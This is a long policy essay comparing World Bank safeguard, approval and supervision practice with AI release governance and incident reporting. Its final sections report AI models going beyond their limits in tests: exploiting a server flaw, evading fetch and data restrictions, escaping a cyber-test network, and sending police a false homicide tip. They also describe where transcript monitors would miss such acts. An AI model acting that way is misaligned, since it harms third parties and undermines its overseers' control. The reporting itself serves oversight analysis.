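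The argument continued at a meeting in April 2016, which ICIJ also covered. Maninder Gill, the Bank official in charge of resettlement policy, said that fewer than half of projects had resettlement plans in 1994 and that all of them now did. Cernea replied, "that is false." ICIJ had found that fewer than a third of the projects likely to cause resettlement had a full plan at approval, and most had only a framework.

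The ESF still allows frameworks when the client does not yet know who will be affected, but the client must finish a full plan before it displaces anyone. In February 2015, Inclusive Development International's *Joint Safeguards Submission on Involuntary Resettlement and Land* objected to a draft of the ESF because a board that votes before anyone has worked out the cost of resettlement cannot tell whether the project is worth its full cost.

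Development banks other than the World Bank also count affected people poorly. The German campaign group Urgewald found displacement in 101 of the 196 projects that the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank approved between 2016 and 2022, with 51,587 households relocated. Urgewald (2022) also found that ADB's project documents were an unreliable source for the number of people affected.

### A costed plan for people who lose from AI

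The bank record supports requiring an organization to count the people who will lose before it deploys AI, to budget for compensating them, and to check on them later. The case for counting and checking is strong, because the World Bank often could not say what had happened to people even when it had promised to restore their incomes. The evidence that a plan improves outcomes is weaker, since no one has compared similar projects with and without plans. The Phase II findings also suggest asking whether the organization has the staff and money to carry out its plan.

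Suppose a city wants software to answer calls to its benefits office and expects to cut 60 jobs that pay $40,000 a year. The city can identify the workers from its payroll. A cut-off date would stop it from shrinking the list by letting temporary contracts expire before the count, which is the opposite of the date's purpose on a road project.

Suppose also that each worker needs six months to find another job, which pays 20% less for the next two years:

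| Cost | Per worker | For 60 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Six months without pay | $20,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Two years of lower pay | $16,000 | $960,000 |
| Retraining | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total** | **$41,000** | **$2,460,000** |

If the software costs $1 million a year, the city saves a net $1.4 million a year, so compensating the workers in full would take about 21 months of savings. The city might still buy it, but officials would see the cost before they voted. They should check on the workers for several years. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 25% less about six years later.

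The land rules are a poor guide to how much the city owes these workers. A government that takes a field forces the owner to give it up, while employers may usually cut jobs if they give notice and any severance the law requires. The fifth standard excludes income losses that do not result directly from a project's use of land. Workers also cannot buy a replacement job on a market, so the city can only estimate the value of the lost job.

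The people who lose work are also much harder to count beyond the city's own payroll. Nobody can list the people the city would have hired in later years, or the translators who lose work because thousands of businesses use the same model. A costed plan is therefore reasonable for a public agency or large company that replaces its own staff, but it would not work for a model developer. Unemployment insurance and taxes should address broader job losses, since they do not depend on tracing each loss to one system.

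People wrongly refused a benefit are more like the families along the road, because a public body has deprived them of something they were entitled to. The agency does not know their names beforehand, but it can estimate their number from a pilot. If 40,000 eligible people apply each year, and the software wrongly refuses 3% of them where officers refused 2%, it would wrongly refuse 1,200 people a year, 400 more than before.

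If the benefit is $600 a month and a correction takes five months, the agency owes each of these people $3,000 in arrears. Paying only the arrears, like paying only market value for the field, leaves out other losses. A family that borrowed to cover rent has also paid interest, and an evicted family does not get its apartment back. The agency could budget for interest, late fees and emergency payments during an appeal. At $500 each for all 1,200 people, this would add $600,000 a year. People an officer would have refused anyway suffer the same harm, so the agency should not limit these payments to the extra 400.

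Later checks matter most for people who don't appeal. If only a quarter of the 1,200 do, the other 900 remain without their money and don't appear in the complaint figures. The agency should have an independent reviewer reassess a random sample of refused claims each year. If the error rate is high, the agency should reopen similar cases without waiting for complaints.

Resettlement planners accept that families will lose their land because they expect the road's benefits to justify the loss. A wrongful refusal has no such justification, so the agency should not treat a compensation budget as permission to keep making mistakes. Because new people apply every month, there is no cut-off date or final audit, and the agency would have to update its estimate and keep checking for as long as it uses the software.

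## The approval decision: pressure to approve, cost and delay

After the client finishes its assessment and resettlement plan, the bank decides whether to lend. By then the bank's staff have usually worked on the loan for a year or more, the government may have announced the project, and both want it to go ahead.

### From assessment to loan contract

An impact assessment does not bind anyone by itself. The assessment for the road on the edge of the capital may recommend a noise barrier, but the government has a duty to the Bank to build it only if the loan contract includes it. Under the Environmental and Social Framework (ESF), the Bank and the borrower agree on an environmental and social commitment plan, which lists actions and deadlines. The plan brings these measures into the contract as covenants, which are legally binding promises by the borrower.

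The value of a covenant depends largely on how much money the Bank still holds when the promise falls due. Suppose the road loan is $100 million:

| Type of condition | Example on the road | If the government does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of effectiveness | Hire a resettlement specialist | The contract does not take effect, and the Bank pays nothing |
| Disbursement condition | Compensate every family on the northern half | The Bank holds back the $40 million for building that half |
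| Dated covenant | Finish the noise barrier within six months of opening | The government is in breach, and the Bank can suspend any payments that remain |

A dated covenant is the weakest of these, because the government will have spent most of the loan by the time the road opens. A disbursement condition is stronger, but enforcing it can leave contractors idle and raise the price of the road, so Bank staff have a reason to accept a doubtful claim that every family has been paid.

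### How rarely the board refuses

Directors almost never vote a loan down. GAO's *Multilateral Development* (1994), an audit for Congress, found that the World Bank's board approved 866 loans between October 1990 and December 1993, including 120 that the United States opposed. The United States had 17% of the votes and opposed these loans mostly because of American legal requirements on human rights and environmental assessment.

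These figures leave out projects that staff or management dropped before a vote. In August 1995 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, dropped Arun III, a large dam planned in Nepal, after the Inspection Panel investigated the project as its first case. The board never voted on the loan. It is hard to know how many other projects safeguards have stopped this way.

Since the board's vote is the main hurdle, staff put much of their effort into getting projects approved. Devex's *Is the World Bank too focused on project approval* describes staff trying to "bullet-proof" projects before the board sees them. Sara Aviel, then the US alternate director, argued that concentrating so much review before approval creates some of the wrong incentives.

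### Sardar Sarovar

The Sardar Sarovar projects in western India consisted of a dam on the Narmada River, a 450-kilometer main canal and a huge network of smaller canals. Supporters said the projects would bring water or power to as many as 40 million people. On 7 March 1985 staff asked the board to approve financing for the dam and the canals, about $450 million in all.

According to the World Bank's *Project Completion Report* (1995) on the dam, directors questioned the arrangements for resettlement and the unfinished environmental studies, but approved the financing anyway. India's environment ministry had not yet cleared the dam. The legal documents contained 16 covenants on resettlement, three on health and three on the environment. None of the Bank's money for the dam was for resettlement or environmental measures, so the Indian states had to pay for these from other sources.

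The plan was to carry out the missing studies during construction. One covenant required an environmental work plan by the end of 1985, but it was still unavailable in October 1992. Opposition grew in the valley and abroad, and in 1991 Japan withdrew its support for the turbines because of problems with resettlement.

That September the Bank commissioned an independent review led by Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, and the Canadian lawyer Thomas Berger. The review, usually called the Morse Commission, cost about $945,000. The Bank paid for it, but the commission hired its own consultants and visited villages where Bank officials had never been.

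It reported in June 1992. The World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), a staff memo with the press releases attached, records the main findings:

- Nobody had properly appraised the projects or gathered enough information about the people they would displace.
- Of the roughly 100,000 people living behind the dam, most would not receive the resettlement benefits that the Bank's own standards required.
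- Nobody had studied the effects downstream, where 6,000 families depended on a fishery.
- The dam would not store enough water for the irrigation system to perform as planned.

Morse praised the Bank's rules and blamed the problems on the failure to follow them. He said studying the effects during construction undermined any chance of protecting the environment. He recommended that the Bank "step back" and that construction stop until the studies were complete, but he did not ask the Bank to stop its payments.

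The Government of Gujarat, whose state would receive most of the water, replied in *No Cancelling Tomorrow* (1992) that the findings were misperceptions and conjecture. It argued that stepping back would condemn the millions of people waiting for the water. Severe drought in parts of Gujarat made this a serious argument for the dam, but not for denying displaced families their land.

The Bank's managers agreed that India had never prepared adequate resettlement plans, but they wanted to set targets rather than step back. In September they sent the directors a paper on what to do next. Although their commission had already disbanded, Morse and Berger wrote to the Bank's president and directors to object. Their letter (Independent Review, 1992) accused management of ignoring or misrepresenting their main findings. For example, the paper said that "only about 24,000" would lose a significant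 share of their land to the canals, but this figure counted families. Morse and Berger put the number of people at 120,000 or more. The paper also described lengthy discussions with their water specialist, but the discussions had consisted of three phone calls.

In October the board chose to continue, provided India met a set of targets by 31 March 1993. Two days before the deadline, India asked the Bank to cancel the undisbursed $181.5 million of its $200 million loan for the dam. India had already spent a separate $100 million credit. It said it would still meet the targets, and the Bank later judged that India had met a substantial part of them.

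By then workers had built about half of the dam. India paid for the rest itself. Its Supreme Court halted construction in 1995 but let it resume, and in 2017 the prime minister inaugurated the finished dam. The Bank's conditions had led to better resettlement policies, especially in Gujarat, but when the families most needed those policies, the Bank had no more payments to withhold.

According to the completion report, the Bank should have enforced its conditions earlier. The report also contains a calculation that helps explain why enforcing them later was so hard. The Bank originally expected a return of 13% a year on the whole investment, and in 1993 it lowered this to 12%. But finishing the project would return 17% a year on the money still to be spent. The economic case for continuing had therefore become stronger as construction went on, although the project as a whole looked slightly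 worse.

Early approval did not save much time either. Construction had to wait for India's environmental clearance, and the Bank estimated that this delayed it by two years or more. The estimated number of people the reservoir would affect rose from 67,340 to 131,245, partly because the population grew and surveys improved. A proper census before the vote would have given the directors a more realistic idea of the resettlement they were approving.

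### The Wapenhans report

Sardar Sarovar could have been one badly managed project. But in February 1992, while Morse's team was still working, the Bank's new president, Lewis Preston, had asked a vice president, Willi Wapenhans, to examine all its lending. Wapenhans reported that autumn. The World Bank's *Getting Results* (1993) summarizes his figures:

| Measure | 1981 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Current projects with major problems | 11% | 20% |
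| Completed projects that evaluators judged satisfactory | 85% | 63% |

Wapenhans attributed much of the decline to an "approval culture" in which "appraisal becomes advocacy", as quoted by Probe International (1995), a group critical of the Bank. Staff advanced by getting loans approved, so they had little reason to tell the board that a project might fail. They also added features to please the board, even when these made the project too complicated for the borrower to carry out.

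The preference for new loans came from the top as well. In a covering memo in the World Bank's *Portfolio Management Task Force* (1992) file, Wapenhans told Preston that staff thought management and the board cared more about new lending than about its results. One member of the task force suggested adding a phrase to the report so that management could tell the board that it too had to change. The East Asia department noted that staff had once spent two-thirds of their time on a project after appraisal but now spent less than half.

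Borrowers often broke their promises once they had the money. Multinational Monitor (1994) reports that only 25% of borrowers for water-supply projects between 1967 and 1989 kept their financial covenants. Global Policy Forum applies roughly the same figure to all Bank projects, which seems to be a mistake. These covenants concerned matters such as water charges rather than resettlement, but the low compliance suggests that the Bank was poor at enforcing contracts in general.

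The decline had other causes besides the approval culture. Wapenhans's team studied 1,715 projects and found that a rise of one percentage point in international interest rates cut the likelihood of success by two points. The 1980s were also a bad decade for many borrowers. The ratings measured whether projects met their goals, not whether they harmed people, so a dam that delivered its water could be rated a success even if it ruined the families it displaced. Still, the report gives good evidence that the Bank had strong reasons to approve loans and weak reasons to look for problems, which would affect safeguards as much as economics.

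Together with Morse's findings, the report helped bring about the World Bank Inspection Panel the following year. The Bank also began to rate how well staff prepared and supervised projects, and created a board committee on results. Thirty years later, the Independent Evaluation Group's *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank* called it arguably the most influential evaluation in the Bank's history. But adding ratings was easier for the Bank than changing what it rewarded. In a second article, the Group conceded that some of the incentives had barely changed, since staff still make their careers by taking projects to the board.

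### What review costs

Borrowers have good reason to complain about the cost of safeguards. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, cites estimates for 2010 that safeguards cost $19.2 million for an average project in Category A, the highest-risk category, and $5.2 million for one in Category B. The projects in the sample averaged about $120 million, so these sums would be 16% and 4% of that average. The share for Category A is probably lower, because the riskiest projects tend to be larger.

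Gallagher and Kilby (2018) found that safeguards applied to more than half of the Bank's investment projects and that projects with them had significant delays. Delay has a cost because it postpones a project's benefits. Suppose the road is worth $200 million to the country and a dollar next year is worth 10% less than a dollar now. Starting six months late then costs about $10 million. If the review itself costs $5 million, the total is about $15 million. If the road has a one-in-five chance of causing $150 million of harm, the review must cut that chance to one in ten to break even. This calculation does not reflect that drivers bear most of the cost of a delay, while the families along the route bear most of the harm.

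The United States has better data on how long assessments take and how many pages they run. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that federal impact statements from 2010 to 2018 took four and a half years on average, and that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged more than 600 pages. The review did not account for all of those years, because agencies also waited for money, designs and other permits. Fewer than 1% of federal projects need a full statement. In 2023 Congress limited statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages for unusually complex projects, not counting appendices.

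Much of the length comes from fear of lawsuits. Agencies add material so that a judge cannot say they missed something, much as World Bank staff prepare a project to withstand the board's criticism. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court tried to reduce that fear. The case was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had rejected the impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, partly because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

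The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, although three of the eight justices who took part gave narrower reasons. The majority told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail to include, and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate. The ruling should make statements shorter, but it also lets agencies draw a project's boundary narrowly. A narrow boundary left the people along the Sardar Sarovar canals without a resettlement plan.

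The World Bank is also trying to speed up. Its president, Ajay Banga, reported in 2024 that the average time to prepare and approve a project had fallen from 19 months to 16, and he aimed for 12 by mid-2025. Some of the time saved may have been pure bureaucracy, but another Center for Global Development analysis, which favors faster lending, notes that rushed projects tend to have worse results. The consequences for affected people will not be clear until the projects approved faster have been running for some years.

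### Borrowers with other lenders to choose from

A government that finds the World Bank too slow can often borrow elsewhere. When the Bank surveyed its clients about its greatest weakness, slow and complex processes were the top answer in Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam. These processes include procurement and financial rules as well as safeguards.

China became the main alternative. According to AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot*, China offered faster preparation, contracts without competitive bidding and looser safeguards. Between 2000 and 2021, low- and middle-income countries accepted $825 billion from China for 4,800 infrastructure projects. Many of these countries would have borrowed from China anyway, because the World Bank could not have lent that much.

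Borrowers can benefit from competition among lenders without leaving the World Bank. Greenstein (2022) studied the negotiations that produced the ESF and found that the spread of lenders with looser rules gave borrowing governments more bargaining power over the Bank's rules. Looking at loan conditions in general, the economist Diego Hernandez found in 2017 that African countries that received more Chinese aid got World Bank loans with fewer conditions.

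The strongest practical argument against strict safeguards is that a government may take its dam to a lender with weaker rules, which could leave the families in the valley worse off than a moderately strict World Bank loan would. But a bank that matches the weakest rules no longer protects anyone. Chinese lenders have also tightened their rules after seeing projects run into local opposition, so competition has not only pushed standards down.

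### Whether review prevents harm

There is little direct evidence that safeguards work. The Independent Evaluation Group's *Safeguards and Sustainability Policies in a Changing World* (2010) was the first evaluation to cover the full set of policies across the World Bank Group. It concluded that the policies had helped to avoid or reduce large-scale harm, although the institutions classified risks inconsistently and did too little to monitor results. The evaluators had studied many projects but could not observe the same projects without safeguards, so their conclusion was an informed judgment.

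Gallagher and Kilby's study is good evidence of delay but weak evidence about harm. According to Boston University's summary, safeguards did not significantly improve project outcomes. But the study measured outcomes by the Bank's own development ratings, so a project could displace fewer people and get no better rating. Projects with safeguards are also riskier to begin with, so if they turn out about as well as safer projects, safeguards may have helped.

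Single cases can be more convincing. The oil companies in Chad and Cameroon moved their pipeline away from a valley after critics read the draft assessment. A randomized trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that factories pollute less when their auditors have no reason to lie, but it tested inspections of working factories rather than approvals. It is reasonable to conclude that review can prevent harm when someone can still change the project and has a reason to do so, though how often that happens is unknown.

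### How AI developers approve a release

AI developers have begun to build their own approval procedures. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI commits not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, the duty to reduce the risk begins during development.

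The advisory group resembles the Bank's safeguard specialists, except that at the Bank the board itself votes. In both cases, the people who decide also want the product. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, the company's risk process covers released models and, in some cases, models that only its staff use.

A review at release can come too late. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Development banks have seldom halted their own work so quickly, though pausing a training run doesn't leave a physical structure half built,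 as halting work on a dam can.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews at several stages. A model needs one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This is the closest AI counterpart to staged disbursement, since each stage exposes more people to the model and gives the company more evidence for the next decision. But if OpenAI decides that a model has passed, it can continue without waiting for an outsider to release money.

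OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model that can write computer viruses, the developer might argue that the model refuses such requests, that a filter catches most of what the model fails to refuse, and that staff can shut off an abusive account within minutes. A reviewer can challenge each step. A safety case is more useful than a list of test scores because the developer states what the scores are supposed to prove.

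Other industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can turn into advocacy, as the Bank's appraisals did. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

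The banks' record strongly suggests that a launch team writing a safety case for managers who have already announced the launch will tend to find that the model is safe. The obvious protection is a reviewer whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors, which may help if the auditors see the safety case before the launch decision.

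### Release pressure and competition

The pressure to release a model is probably greater than the pressure to approve a loan. World Bank staff earn promotion by getting loans approved. Many employees of AI companies own shares whose value depends on the company staying ahead of its competitors, and the company can lose customers if it delays a release by two months. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

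Competition can also loosen the rules. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. The company says it would do so publicly, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A development bank reasons similarly when a borrower threatens to go to China, since if the harm will happen anyway, being strict only loses business. For AI, this argument holds only where the rival's model really makes the same harm possible, and even then, a second model that helps people write viruses can add to the number of attacks.

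Common rules are the usual answer to such competition, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements. It also backed four California bills, including ones on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. A company that expects to spend heavily on safety has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same. But Greenstein's findings suggest that companies will also use competitors as a bargaining tool while lawmakers write the rules, for instance by warning that strict rules will let Chinese developers take over the market.

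### Who has to prove what

Reviewers often cannot tell whether a project or model is safe. What happens then depends on who bears the burden of proof:

| Who must prove what | Example | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant must show that the risk is acceptable | A World Bank loan, at least on paper | The project waits |
| The applicant must complete a procedure | A US impact statement | The project goes ahead once the documents are complete |
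| The government must show that the danger is serious | The AI bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 | The model goes ahead |

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the US government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

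There are good reasons to make a government prove its case. Officials can be overcautious, because people blame them for a disaster but seldom for a useful product that never appeared. A government with the power to block models could also use that power against companies it dislikes, and a court would make that harder.

The difficulty is that the developer has most of the evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how much the burden of proof matters. METR thought the risk was probably low, but that the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment. That finding might keep Anthropic's models off the market if the company had to prove to a regulator that they were safe, but it would be almost useless to a government that had to prove an imminent catastrophe. The word "imminent" would also exclude dangers that build up over several years.

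The burden of proof at the Sardar Sarovar dam shifted although no one changed the rules. In 1985 India was supposed to show that it could resettle people properly, but by 1992 the dam was rising and Morse and Berger had to show why construction should stop. The same shift can happen after an AI release, since thousands of businesses may depend on a model within weeks, and withdrawing it would then hurt them as well as the developer.

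A legislature could avoid part of this problem by borrowing from the Pelosi Amendment. It could bar the release of the most capable models until the developer had given a regulator a complete safety case and a fixed time to read it, perhaps 30 days. The regulator would get the documents and the time without having to prove any danger. It would still need evidence to block the release after that, but it could look for that evidence before the model was in use.

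## Supervision after approval

After a government signs the loan for a road, the work may take five years or more. Bank staff have to find out whether the families received their money, whether the contractor built the noise barrier, and whether anything unexpected has gone wrong. They get most of their information from the government itself.

### How a bank finds out what is happening

Under the Environmental and Social Framework (ESF), the borrower monitors its own project and reports to the Bank at least once a year. The borrower in turn relies on a contractor to run the site and on a supervising engineer, usually from a consulting firm that the roads agency has hired, to check the contractor's work. Bad news may therefore pass through three organizations before it reaches the Bank, and each could get the blame for it.

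This reporting is often poor. In 2016 the World Bank examined 38 projects in Uganda covered by its safeguard policies. According to its *Lessons Learned and Agenda for Action* (2016), the government did not report systematically on environmental and social matters, and its project offices had too few staff to do so. The Bank's own internal reports focused more on purchasing and payments.

Bank staff also visit, often about twice a year. After each visit they write down what they found and what the borrower agreed to do, and they rate its safeguard performance on a six-point scale from Highly Satisfactory to Highly Unsatisfactory.

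The borrower must promptly notify the Bank of any accident or incident that seriously affects workers, communities or the environment, such as a death on the site, without waiting for the next visit or annual report. Its commitment plan usually allows 48 hours from when the borrower learns of the incident, so the deadline does not help if the contractor hides it.

Outside monitors can check what the borrower reports. From 2015 the International Labour Organization (ILO) monitored the cotton harvest in Uzbekistan, where the state had long forced people to pick. The World Bank was financing farming and irrigation there and could suspend its loans if the monitors found forced or child labor in project areas. Human rights groups objected that the early monitoring teams included people from state-aligned bodies and that officials coached the pickers. The ILO reported that systematic forced labor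 had ended by the 2021 harvest. A new president and a foreign boycott of Uzbek cotton had also pushed for that change, so the monitors' share of the credit is unclear.

If a borrower breaks its promises, the Bank can suspend payments and eventually cancel the loan. The Bank keeps its influence over the borrower during a suspension, because the borrower can still receive the money by complying, but gives up that influence if it cancels the loan.

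### Adaptive management

Under the Bank's older system, the regional safeguard advisers, who were independent of the project teams, approved the risk categories and the main documents for the riskiest projects. After that, they had no part in overseeing a project.

The ESF relies instead on adaptive management, which means adjusting the risk rating, the staffing and the protective measures as circumstances change. Suppose the contractor on the capital's road decides to bring in 400 men from elsewhere rather than hire locally. The Bank's specialist should then consider raising the project's risk rating and visiting more often. The government might have to add a code of conduct for workers and a confidential way to report abuse.

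Staff might use the option of adapting a project later as an excuse for weak preparation, much as the Bank put off the environmental studies at Sardar Sarovar. Adaptive management can avoid this only if the Bank learns of problems while it still has money to withhold, and is willing to withhold it.

The Independent Evaluation Group's November 2024 plan for evaluating the ESF shows how little evidence there was on how well this works, and it reaches no conclusion. Only 188 projects under the framework had closed, and 33 of these had completion reports, so the evaluators ruled out extensive field studies. The Bank's data systems might record that staff had changed a risk rating but not why.

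In 2010 the same evaluators recommended that projects include indicators of environmental and social results. By 2024 the Bank had better-trained staff and a system for tracking borrowers' performance, but it had made less progress on indicators. A rating of Satisfactory is a specialist's opinion, which others could check against an indicator such as the share of displaced families who have regained their old income.

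### The road from Kamwenge to Fort Portal

In the Uganda Transport Sector Development Project, workers on a Bank-financed road sexually abused girls. Bank staff had plenty of warnings that the project was going badly. The Bank lent $190 million for the wider project in 2009 and added $75 million in June 2011, mainly to upgrade a 66-kilometer road in western Uganda.

According to the World Bank's review, preparation was hurried because the new money had to be committed within the fiscal year. The impact assessment proposed Category A, but the Bank changed this to Category B without recording a reason, which meant less money for supervision and less scrutiny. Staff concentrated on the roughly 2,200 people who would lose land or other property. The assessment did warn that workers' camps could become "hotspots for prostitution or illicit sexual relationships", but nobody turned this warning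 into a costed protective measure, and the construction contract didn't mention the risk.

The contractor arrived in August 2013, and the project brought in more than 400 workers. The trouble then developed as follows:

| Date | What the Bank learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Work had begun before everyone received compensation, and the quarries ignored basic safety rules | The project got the lowest possible social rating and a corrective plan |
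| July to November 2014 | The violations continued | Work stopped, resumed, stopped again and resumed; staff raised the rating by two steps |
| December 2014 | People in the town of Bigodi complained about abuse by road workers | Two visits by largely the same project team did not substantiate the claims |
| May 2015 | Joy for Children Uganda, a local charity, had studied the abuse | A joint visit confirmed two cases of child sexual abuse |
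| September 2015 | The community complained again | The Bank suspended payments in October and canceled the financing in December |

The Bank's staff noticed many of the contractor's violations but did not use their power to stop them. They asked three times for the contractor's plan for managing environmental and social risks on the site, which should have existed before work began. They did not receive it until at least two years into construction. The review concluded that payments should have stayed suspended until the contractor had clearly improved. Instead, the higher rating in November 2014 gave the impression that the project was recovering, less than a month before the first complaint about abuse.

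The abuse itself was harder for the Bank to detect because, until April 2015, its visiting teams included only one junior social specialist. In late April, local teachers told a visiting team that they knew of no child abuse. Some staff distrusted the charity Joy for Children Uganda because it was also campaigning over the Bank's safeguard policies. The Bank later called its reluctance to work with the charity a mistake. Management also had gaps, with one transport manager covering all of Africa and only an acting country manager in Uganda for several months.

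The Bank also endangered the people who complained. Staff in Kampala opened their letter to the Inspection Panel, and the Bank shared it with the roads authority. The Bank then set up a telephone line for reporting retaliation and received no reports.

The Inspection Panel did not register the first complaint, because management had not yet had a chance to deal with it. It registered the second in September 2015 and delivered its investigation report in August 2016, according to its *Transport Sector Development Project* page. The Panel found that the Bank had broken its own policies many times and that this had contributed to harm, some of it extremely grave. Management agreed that it had prepared and supervised the project badly.

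The World Bank canceled the loan before the Panel had investigated, which the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, called a "highly unusual step" (World Bank, 2016). The cancellation was a strong warning to other borrowers, but it also ended the Bank's contractual leverage over the road. A firm suspension in 2014 would have put pressure on the contractor while the Bank still had that leverage, and might have protected some of the girls.

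### What the Bank changed

Management promised to keep the regional advisers involved after approval, with regular monitoring of high-risk projects. A monthly committee would discuss the most difficult ones.

After its first guidance on the influx of workers, the Bank began to screen projects for the risk of sexual exploitation and abuse, and in 2018 it published detailed guidance for major construction works, according to the Independent Evaluation Group. This guidance is advisory, but the measures a project adopts from it go into the project's commitment plan, which binds the borrower. In 2019 and 2020 the Bank added requirements for contractors to its purchasing rules. Since 2021, a contractor that fails to meet its obligations to prevent such abuse can lose access to Bank-financed contracts for two years.

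The contract rules are probably the most useful of these changes, because the contractor employs the men and controls the camp. In Uganda, the contractor bid 30% less than the Bank's team had estimated, and the contract set aside no money for preventing abuse. Requiring bidders to include the cost of prevention keeps them from winning the contract by leaving it out.

The Bank clearly learned from the case, but it is less clear how much safer its projects have become. A 2016 review of child-protection risks in other Ugandan projects found no evidence that those projects had contributed to similar abuse, but it did find that project documents were generally weak at identifying risks to children. By June 2022, management was responding to a Panel investigation of another Ugandan road (World Bank, *Management Report and Recommendation in Response to the Inspection Panel Investigation Report*,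 2022). The second investigation does not by itself show that the same failures happened again.

The reforms began with a complaint. Families along the road already knew about the abuse, but the Bank's own supervision, through borrower reports, ratings and visits, had failed to reveal it. The Accountability Research Center (2018) credits the people of Bigodi, their allies and international press coverage with forcing the Bank to deal with both the abuse and its own policies.

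### Monitoring and incident reports for AI

The EU AI Act also relies on self-reporting. Under Article 72, the developer of a high-risk system must collect and analyze data on how the system performs for as long as people use it. Much of this data has to come from deployers, which must monitor the system and tell the developer about serious incidents. Under Article 73, the developer must report those incidents to a national authority.

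Two American states have passed incident-reporting laws for developers of the most capable models:

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Generally 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
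| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |

The EU Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay.

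These rules have the same weakness as the banks' 48-hour rule, because the time limit starts only when someone notices the incident. A benefits office might wrongly refuse disabled applicants more often than others for a year before anyone compares the figures, because each refusal on its own would look like an ordinary mistake.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described what its Claude models did on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms it should not have, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world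 impact".

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description, though the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

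The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, by most accounts. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

A reporting deadline would have made little difference. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before it notified the police. A 15-day limit counted from discovery would have expired on 13 October, after Anthropic had told the police. New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the notice forward by about six days. The tip also seems too minor to count as an incident under either state's law, and those laws require a report to a state office, not to the organization that received the false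 information.

A duty to notify the people affected would also be useful. The EU's data protection law already requires companies to tell people when a data breach puts them at high risk. A similar rule for AI developers would at least have given the police a right to know.

### Whether outside monitors would have helped

The evidence for outside monitors is better than the evidence for deadlines. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access. In 9 of the model's 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found this itself and published it in August 2026.

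METR helped less directly. Anthropic found the fourth break-in by Claude only while gathering records for METR, about seven months after it happened in January 2026.

But outside monitors would struggle to read everything. After the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incidents as serious as the four break-ins. A monitor with a small staff would have to rely on similar software, and could miss harmful actions that the software had not been set up to find. For example, a monitor looking for break-ins might well ignore a politely worded message to the police.

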